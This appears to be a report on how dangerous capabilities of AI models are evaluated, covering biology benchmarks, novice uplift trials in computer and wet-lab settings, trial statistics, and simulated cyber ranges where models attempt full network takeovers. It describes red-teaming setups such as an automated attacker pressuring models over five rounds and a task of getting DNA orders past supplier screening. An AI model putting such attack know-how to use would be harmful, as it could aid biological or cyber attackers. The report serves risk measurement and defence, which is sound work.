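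The Hugging Face intrusion showed that the conclusion about breakthrough capabilities no longer describes leading models. The most outdated results are probably the 6% success rate at exploiting vulnerabilities and the description of a model that gets stuck on wrong command options and repeats minor variations of a failed approach. A current model's score on the same 50 challenges would show how much has changed. The cost survey is less outdated because it measured the work of people without AI, but its cost shares will shift if attackers start relying on AI for the expensive stages.

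For the biological framework, seven experts and eight people with little biological training turned the tasks into 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, or about 26 per task. The non-experts' role was to imitate attackers without specialist knowledge. Each task went to at least three writers, or five if the experts thought AI could help with it extensively. The researchers then removed questions that were easy to answer without AI, so the test focuses on questions where AI could provide uplift. They also merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

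Keeping each question attached to a task also lets an evaluator read the scores task by task. Ackerman and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions on practical know-how, but whose correct answers to the other 25% add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. Its overall score would be low even though it could take an actor through a whole step. A total score would also give some steps more weight than others without good reason. The acquisition and production categories contain 40% of the questions, partly because they contain the most tasks, but that share doesn't measure how often attackers fail there. The paper presents the questions but doesn't report any model's scores on them.

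### From answering questions to using tools

A model may know which software an attacker needs but be unable to run it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested both abilities in seven models released between February and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biological design tools are programs that predict or generate things such as protein structures. Most require expertise to operate, and the worry is that an AI agent could operate them for someone who lacks it.

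The selection test had 61 questions: 32 asked which tool performs a given function, and 29 described a specific design goal that carried some risk. In each of three runs, the agents answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once without a list. On the questions about functions, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list. All seven did worse on the design goals. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower. The two sets contained different questions, so the design-goal questions may have been harder.

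In the operation test, agents had to get two tools working. One predicts which mutations might help a virus escape the immune system, and the other designs proteins. For the first tool, an attempt succeeded only if the agent's final figure was within 0.01 of the correct one. The agents that tried could generally do this, but not every time, and many failures came from a single slip in an otherwise sensible approach. Lee and colleagues think a careful user, even one new to the tool, might have caught such slips. If so, these tests understate what a person and an agent could do together.

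The researchers also varied how much biology the user's instructions contained, to imitate actors with different levels of expertise. More detail did not reliably help, because it was often unrelated to what was going wrong. This weakens the assumption that experts will always get more out of an agent than novices. But the work was done entirely on computers, and nobody checked whether the designed proteins would function.

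Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) also tested one of the three tasks in their benchmark, *ABC-Bench*, in a laboratory. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. The agent designs DNA fragments, tries to get fragments past the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and writes code for a laboratory robot that joins fragments. In three laboratory trials of the robot task with harmless DNA, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions, while a person loaded the code and passed on any error messages. All three trials produced the correct DNA.

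The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, so the simulated proxy task underestimated its real skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model did not always check its code when working alone, whereas in the laboratory it kept revising until the code ran.

### Separating what a model knows from what it gives away

Models refused requests in all these tests. In the RAND study's task on the Lassa virus, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused every request or a filter blocked it, so their scores on that task don't measure their ability. *FUSE* avoids confusing refusal with inability by measuring knowledge, resistance to pressure and the usability of answers as three separate links in a path to misuse. It assumes a user who has a general scientific education but no expertise in the field, and who uses the model only through its public interface.

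For knowledge, each of the twelve models answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of them right, so the framework estimates ability from a formula that allows for guessing:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 0.625. As the question becomes very hard for the model, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the probability falls towards 0.25, the level of guessing. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 44% in chemistry was therefore only 19 percentage points above chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%.

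For the second link, an automated attacker tried to persuade each model to help in 298 scenarios, over five rounds of increasing pressure. Another AI model graded the defence from 0 to 100. The test of the third link used 200 open-ended questions. It measured how often a model gave no usable answer and how harmful its other answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Models with similar scores on one component could differ widely on another. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average knowledge, but their defence scores were 89.9 and 60.2. Once models complied, they differed much less, with average harm scores between 69 and 78.

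The harm results also depend on whether the evaluator counts blank responses as refusals. Expected harm per question is the share of questions a model answered multiplied by the average harm of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no usable answer to 18% of the questions, and its other answers averaged 77.96, so its expected harm was 0.82 × 77.96, or about 63.9. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question and had a higher expected harm, 69.6. But only 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's responses were refusals in words. Another 17% were blank, probably because a filter outside the model had removed them. If the filter were switched off and those answers resembled the rest, Claude Opus 4.8's expected harm would be about 77.2, higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

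The second link tests safeguards, so a developer who wants to know whether safeguards are necessary should look at the other two links, though both have weaknesses. Only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest are ordinary science. The AI grader also gave answers harm scores about 18 points higher than three human experts did, although it ranked the answers in a broadly similar order. *FUSE* therefore uses the grader's scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

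### Setting a comparison and a passing level

Evaluators need to know how people would do on a task to interpret a model's score. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming, and gave them up to five hours per task without AI. The experts averaged 0.33 out of 1 on designing fragments, 0.22 on screening and 0.20 on the robot task. All eight models beat the median expert on every task for which they had a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 on the robot task.

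Those margins probably exaggerate the models' lead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program instead of writing code, and some of the experts lost points for coding errors. The scores also include partial credit, so an evaluator could not use them directly in the product rule.

Comparing a model with experts also does not measure uplift. A model may help a novice a great deal without matching an expert, and may help an expert only a little even if it does.

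Thresholds are often harder to interpret than scores. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They found that Anthropic had set one threshold for Claude Opus 4 at five times the performance of people with only the internet, who scored 25%. That equals 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether scores could exceed 100%, so readers could not tell what result would have counted as dangerous.

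### What component tests are good for

Component tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model. Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 per task for the human comparison, about $7,000 in total, and a program grades each new model automatically. *FUSE* collected more than 45,000 answers to its knowledge questions alone. A developer can also rerun the same test after changing a safeguard, or use it to compare models released years apart. Both are much harder with human trials, which need new participants each time.

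Component results also show where a safeguard is needed. After seeing their three sets of scores, Liu and colleagues recommended that developers block help with evading DNA screening for all users, but vary access by user for help with fragment design and laboratory robots, which have many legitimate uses. A single result for the whole route would not have supported that distinction. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly use their stage-by-stage results to suggest where defenders should expect attacks to become cheaper.

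### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that most of the public biology benchmarks companies used were already saturated. Two of the three most common were largely saturated, and the third was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities, and models had outscored the experts on this test too.

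Once models score near the maximum on a test, evaluators no longer have the reassurance of a low score, but the high scores don't establish that the models are dangerous. Ho and Berg call a high score ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work.

The problem has grown since their review. Models have already achieved perfect scores on the two *ABC-Bench* tasks that draw on published methods, though Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design excludes the attempts it refused, which were more than half. In a small cybersecurity trial, *FUSE* found that three models scored above 98% on 75 public questions. One was GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, so evaluators can learn almost nothing about a model released in 2026 from its passing that test.

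Some evaluators have responded by writing harder tests. The *ABC-Bench* screening task has no published solution to copy, and the best score on it was 0.78. Newer tests also ask agents to complete work instead of answering questions, which partly addresses Ho and Berg's complaint about question sets. But harder tests only delay saturation. A saturated test is still useful for checking small or weak models, and for the strongest models, developers can at least learn from it which barrier to stop relying on. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in giving Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards on these grounds, even though the evidence that the model could help amateurs build a weapon was not strong.

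### Missing steps and leaked answers

Every list of steps leaves something out. Liu and colleagues say that their three tasks do not cover the whole route and that writing code is enough to do well on most of them. *FUSE* excludes long autonomous operations and anything physical. Ackerman and colleagues warn that attackers may have stronger motives than test designers to find an unexpected route. The team asked its experts for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years, but the field may change before then. The RAND report cites a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019.

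Publishing a list of component capabilities lets other people find gaps in it. Ackerman and colleagues say that critics can challenge the structure of their schema, and evaluators can revise one task without rebuilding the rest. However, they restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. Outsiders can therefore criticise the schema's categories and elements, but not the detailed task list.

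Tests can also be contaminated, meaning that their questions or answers have entered a model's training data. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this by using private challenges, and Lee and colleagues have not released their selection questions. *FUSE* drew its knowledge questions from public sources, which makes it more vulnerable to contamination.

Keeping tests private makes their results harder to check. Ho and Berg found that companies described most of their private tests so briefly that readers had to take the results on trust, and that concern about helping attackers could not explain all the omissions. Outside bodies could run private tests and publish the scoring rules without the questions. That would protect the questions and make it harder for a company to choose a test its model will pass.

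### Skills that text cannot test

The most persistent objection is that building a biological weapon requires skills no written test can measure. "Tacit knowledge" is knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Some of it is physical, such as the handling skill that comes from repeating a procedure. Ho and Berg found that the companies' tests did not capture this physical knowledge and barely covered access to equipment. Virologists have told researchers that the necessary laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

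Ho and Berg think both points are valid but possibly overstated. Expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other barriers. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, and models do well on tests of it. Many people already have access to a laboratory and its equipment. These replies make it harder to rule out the danger, but they do not show that a novice with a model would succeed.

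Automation could weaken the objection further. In the *ABC-Bench* trials, the robot did the liquid handling, so a person needed less manual skill for that procedure. But someone had to own the robot, set it up and tell the model where everything was, and the procedure was a standard one using a commercial kit.

For models released in 2026, the objection still largely holds. The *ABC-Bench* trials covered one procedure with an older model, and the RAND study involved no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a developer's safety tests on a new model, includes a study in which people spent five hours writing a plan for a virology task with a model's help. The report acknowledges that, without laboratory work, the study could not capture tacit knowledge, practical skill or access to materials, or show whether the plans would work. Ho and Berg expected that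 only physical trials could settle the matter. The wet-laboratory trial described earlier has since been run, but it used older models.

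## What do trials with people show in biology?

In trials, novices have gained a great deal from AI when answering questions or writing protocols, but much less, if anything, when working at a laboratory bench. AI models' good scores on written tests had suggested that novices would gain more at the bench. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability to do laboratory work.

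### Answering questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background worked through the question sets over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer task each, under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

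AI raised the novices' statistically adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The gain varied a good deal between task sets, as these average scores (out of 1) show.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
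| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| DNA fragment design, from *ABC-Bench* | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

The long-form virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They also left a required section out of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

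Novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on the Virology Capabilities Test (0.277 to 0.222) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (0.413 to 0.310). The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test (0.325 to 0.253). However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the results might have been quite different if they had also had AI.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 0.492, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Wrong answers matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a single one can ruin every later step.

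The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight task sets. They produced many answers, which narrows the confidence interval, but another ten people might have used the models better or worse. A few participants also found some of the questions from two public tests online. The general finding is probably sound, since the gain was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets, but its exact size is less certain.

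### Writing a protocol

The protocol-writing result that CSIS quoted, 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The Institute scores protocols out of ten and treats those below five as infeasible because they lack at least one essential component. It has also carried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores are valid.

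The Institute published the odds ratio without the success rates, and the same ratio can correspond to very different changes in those rates. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that about 34% of the AI group did. If 50% of the internet group wrote one, about 82% of the AI group did.

It is also unclear how much the participants contributed. According to the same report, models had been able to write feasible protocols by themselves since late 2024, so a participant could have succeeded by passing on what the model wrote, without understanding it well enough to follow it or notice when something went wrong. The result is still relevant to the Plan step, because an attacker can use a plan without having written it.

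Earlier trials of written plans found smaller effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) lists the published studies. In 2024, people with AI scored 0.94 times as high as people without it in a RAND trial with 15 teams, and 1.15 times as high in an OpenAI trial with 100 participants. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high as people without AI, which was a statistically significant difference.

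### Working at a laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the wet-laboratory trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, which took place in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

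The trial's five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence.

Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as many times as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

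The table shows how many people succeeded. The counts for single tasks follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
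| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **Core sequence** | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a P-value of 0.059, meaning a gain at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average.

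Among participants who kept up their attendance, 51 of 64 people with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 40 of 64 without it. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.025), but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone who started, because people dropped out after random assignment and those who stayed may differ between the groups. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result by chance more likely.

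### Why the outcome and the components differ

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but four people in that group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the other group. Chance could easily account for a difference of one person.

The AI group's largest gain was in growing cells, where 11 more people succeeded than in the internet group, but more than half of the internet group could do this without AI. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the AI group did slightly worse at it. Nobody can complete the core sequence without completing its hardest step, so at most 12 people in the AI group could have completed the whole sequence, however many of them grew cells. The limit for the internet group was 9, set by virus production.

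The results also provide an empirical test of the product rule. Multiplying the three success rates predicts that 1.21% of the internet group and 1.95% of the AI group would succeed at all three tasks, or about 1 and 1.5 people. The actual numbers were five and four, so people who succeeded at one task evidently tended to succeed at the others. This is partly because the trial required participants to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. Differences in skill probably account for much of the rest. An evaluator who had run the three tasks on separate groups of people and multiplied the scores would have underestimated the overall success rate in both groups and predicted a rise of about 60% with AI.

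Even the core sequence was closer to three component tests that the same person had to pass than to a full outcome-based test. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants didn't have to use DNA they had assembled themselves. They also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a full run could well have been harder.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about the effect and updates them with the data. The model allows for differences in how much AI helps with each task and in how skilled each participant is. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people complete a task without AI, the best estimate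 is that about 14% would complete it with AI, with a plausible range from 7% to 26%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

The model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the factor of 1.42 three times would wrongly give a ratio of about 2.9, because it would not account for each task's results or the tendency for the same people to succeed at several tasks.

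The AI group also did better on partial credit. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a group that starts more tasks has an advantage on all the later steps.

The results also depend on which steps are measured. Ten people in each group reached the official halfway mark for virus production, yet 14 in the AI group passed the final test. The researchers had lowered the threshold for that test after the study, but before they knew who was in which group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant. That seems fair, as long as readers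 do not take the trend as evidence that more people would reach the end.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for at least 80%. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

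n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

In this formula, p is the success rate without AI, q is the rate with AI, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power. With p = 0.066 and q = 0.22, it gives about 77 people. So a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 22%, more than a threefold increase. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used can detect a slightly smaller rise, but they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

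Rare outcomes are hard to study because the difference between two small rates is small, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. A trial needs about 39 people in each group to detect a doubling from 30% to 60%, but nearly 320 in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Completing the core sequence was rarer than the researchers had expected. They based the size of the trial on pilot work, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete it. Experts and experienced forecasters later predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The pilot's estimates were least accurate for assembling DNA. They suggested that AI would raise success from 58.5% to 85.5%, but fewer than a fifth of either group succeeded in the trial.

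The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that uplift is absent. The confidence interval runs from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.62-fold increase. The results do count against a much larger effect, such as a fivefold increase. That would have raised the success rate to about 33%, and a trial with 53 people in each group would have had a 95% chance of detecting it.

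Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results like this with an equivalence test. Researchers decide before the trial how large an effect would matter, then check afterwards whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above the upper limit and one to rule out effects below the lower limit. To claim safety, researchers then need evidence that the effect is small, and failing to find a difference is not enough.

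In the laboratory trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the rate of completing the core sequence runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group. The researchers did not set a limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalence. The trial would have shown equivalence with a limit of 10 points either way, but not with a limit of 5. Choosing a limit now would let anyone pick the conclusion they preferred. Even 10 points might be too wide, since it would allow the success rate to rise from 6.6% to 16.6%.

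Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase with that power, but it would have needed more than 500 people in each group to detect a doubling.

### Three groups and an uplift ratio

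A comparison between people with AI and people without it cannot show how much the people contributed. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend three groups: people with ordinary tools such as internet search, AI working alone, and people working with AI. They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

An uplift ratio of 1 means no uplift. They also define a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as much as a model alone, so the synergy ratio was about 0.5 even though AI helped the novices. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the uplift ratio was about 4 and the synergy ratio about 1, which means that AI helped the novices a lot but they did about as well as the models alone.

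The third group, in which AI works alone, is harder to include in laboratory trials because a language model cannot handle liquids unless somebody connects it to a robot. This group is therefore most useful in trials of written work.

The uplift ratio divides by zero when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has enabled someone to do what they could not do before, and want it to receive the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a small trial can also record no successes by chance. If the true rate is 2%, there is about a 22% chance that all 76 people in a group fail. A single success in the AI group would then produce an infinite ratio, although one success against none is no evidence of a difference. If neither group has a success, the ratio is undefined.

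The ratio also can't rise far when people already do well without AI. On the long-form virology task, novices without AI scored 0.582, so even perfect scores with AI would have produced a ratio of only 1.7. A ratio also doesn't measure absolute risk, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold. Publishing the success rates with and without AI, along with the number of people tested, would solve most of these problems.

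### Do written tests predict laboratory work?

Evaluators rarely check whether a proxy task predicts performance on the task it replaces. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to do so. Researchers score each task numerically on features such as its complexity, the chemistry it requires and the tools it needs, and use the scores to calculate how similar the proxy and the target are. They then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to see whether uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target. If proxies usually work above a certain level of similarity, evaluators have some basis for trusting a new proxy that is at least that similar to its target.

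The proposal does not yet have data behind it, and its standards need work. In one place, the paper asks for a proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in the target. In another, it accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. A worked example with invented numbers calculates the chance that a proxy is valid as

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity))

The formula gives 88% for a proxy with a similarity of 0.78. But it also gives 68% for a proxy with a similarity of zero, so anyone using it will have to estimate its numbers from real trials. Researchers also can't measure performance on a harmful task, so they have to validate proxies on safe tasks and assume that the relationship holds for harmful ones.

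The laboratory trial is one of the few that allow written test scores to be compared with practical results. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on written tests, including questions about cloning, yet the AI group did no better at assembling DNA. The two studies of novices used many of the same models, but AI multiplied accuracy on computer tasks by about 3.5 and success in the laboratory by an estimated 1.4. These figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks and participants differed. They do suggest that evaluators should not assume that uplift on a written test will carry over to laboratory work.

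The tacit-knowledge objection may put too much weight on physical skill. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half the internet group managed it. Still, there is some evidence that hands-on skill is the explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe.

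At the DNA stage, the models often gave participants the wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to request the right ones. An expert might have spotted the mistakes, but none of these trials gave AI to experts, so they cannot show how much it would help someone who already had laboratory training.

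Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though models can comment on photographs of an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship in their trial. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of growing cells successfully, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Neither finding shows that more use causes more success, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder in the laboratory.

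### Laboratory trials with newer models

As of October 2026, no published laboratory trial has tested novices with models released in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute says novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but it has not published a comparison with people who had only the internet. A trial takes months to plan and run, so companies have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results come out.

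Newer models would probably give better advice on assembling DNA, since some now get perfect scores on the fragment design task in *ABC-Bench*. That could remove one of the main obstacles in the 2025 trial, but it might not raise the overall success rate by much, because producing the virus was about as hard, and fewer than one in five people in either group produced it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, particularly if developers combine models with easier interfaces or laboratory automation.

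## What do full attack simulations show in cybersecurity?

Outcome tests can come much closer to a real attack in cybersecurity than in biology because the whole operation can take place on computers. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and the researchers still had to give participants the DNA and the equipment. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can build a simulated company network from ordinary operating systems and login services, so taking control of it requires much the same work as taking control of a real one. After a model attacks the network, the evaluator can reset it and run the test again.

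### From quizzes to scenarios

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, published in November 2025, gives a short history of these tests. (Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, supplied Rodriguez and colleagues with their 50 challenges.) Evaluators began with multiple-choice questions, then borrowed or imitated challenges from hacking competitions, which were harder but often unrealistic. By 2025 most evaluators used tasks that isolate one skill, such as exploiting a software flaw or disabling a firewall. Some recent models had mostly saturated these tasks, including the hard ones. Irregular therefore built scenarios that require a model to link many tasks, and at that time no model it had tested could solve any of the scenarios.

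Irregular has a commercial interest in this account, since it provides tests to AI companies and names OpenAI and Anthropic among their users. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also turned to simulated networks. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* discusses the limits of capture-the-flag tests and the institute's work on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with varied operating systems and realistic layouts. AISI also had commercial help. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ready-made ranges and quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ones used in AISI's research.

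*CyScenarioBench* explains how Irregular designs and evaluates its simulations. Irregular studies real incidents and draws each one as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new network based on the tree. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model can try to deceive and monitoring tools that react to its actions. The evaluators record where a model takes a wrong branch, loses track of what it has already done or fails to recover from its own mistake.

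Tests of single tasks would miss all of these failures. Irregular concludes that such tests "underestimate operational risk", but they overestimate the risk from a model that cannot link its skills.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Experts planted weaknesses in the network and arranged them into a chain of 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network, explores it and tries to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

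AISI records whether the model finishes and how many of the 32 steps it completes. The first is an outcome score and the second is partial credit. In the standard test, each model gets ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs, by Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table also includes GLM-5.2, an earlier model with published weights. A dash marks an average that AISI did not state.

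| Model | Results published | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By the time of the Kimi K3 tests, one of the two best models had finished 6 of its 10 runs and the other had finished 7 of 10. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps.

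Kimi K3's one complete run illustrates why a rule-out argument needs a step that the actor cannot avoid. UK AISI / CAISI also tested the model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the hardest milestone, running code of its own choosing, which the best models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An evaluator who assumed that an attacker needs this skill would have wrongly ruled out the network takeover that Kimi K3 completed.

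### What partial credit adds

Until April 2026, every model's outcome score on The Last Ones was zero, but some models completed more steps than others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. AISI could therefore use step counts to estimate how far open-weight models trailed the leaders, even though neither model had finished the range.

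Partial credit also shows where runs stop. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. An evaluator could investigate by starting new runs at step 11 with the earlier steps already done, which would in effect be a component test.

The same problem came up on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

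Average step counts can also mislead. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, mostly because three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18, so in failed runs the two models were less than two steps apart on average. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but without its one complete run it would have averaged about 15, slightly below Opus 4.6.

### How a small gain per step can double the outcome

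Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and that a run ended at the first failure. The completion rate would then be the success rate per step multiplied by itself 32 times, so

success per step = (completion rate)^(1/32)

| Completion rate | Success per step | Failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 1.6% |

A gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the completion rate, but both models would look close to perfect on a component test. By the sample-size formula from the biology trials, an evaluator would need about 900 attempts at a single step with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 40 full runs with each model. Those 40 runs would include between 760 and 1,010 attempts at individual steps, so the full simulation doesn't save any work, but it makes the difference large enough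 to notice.

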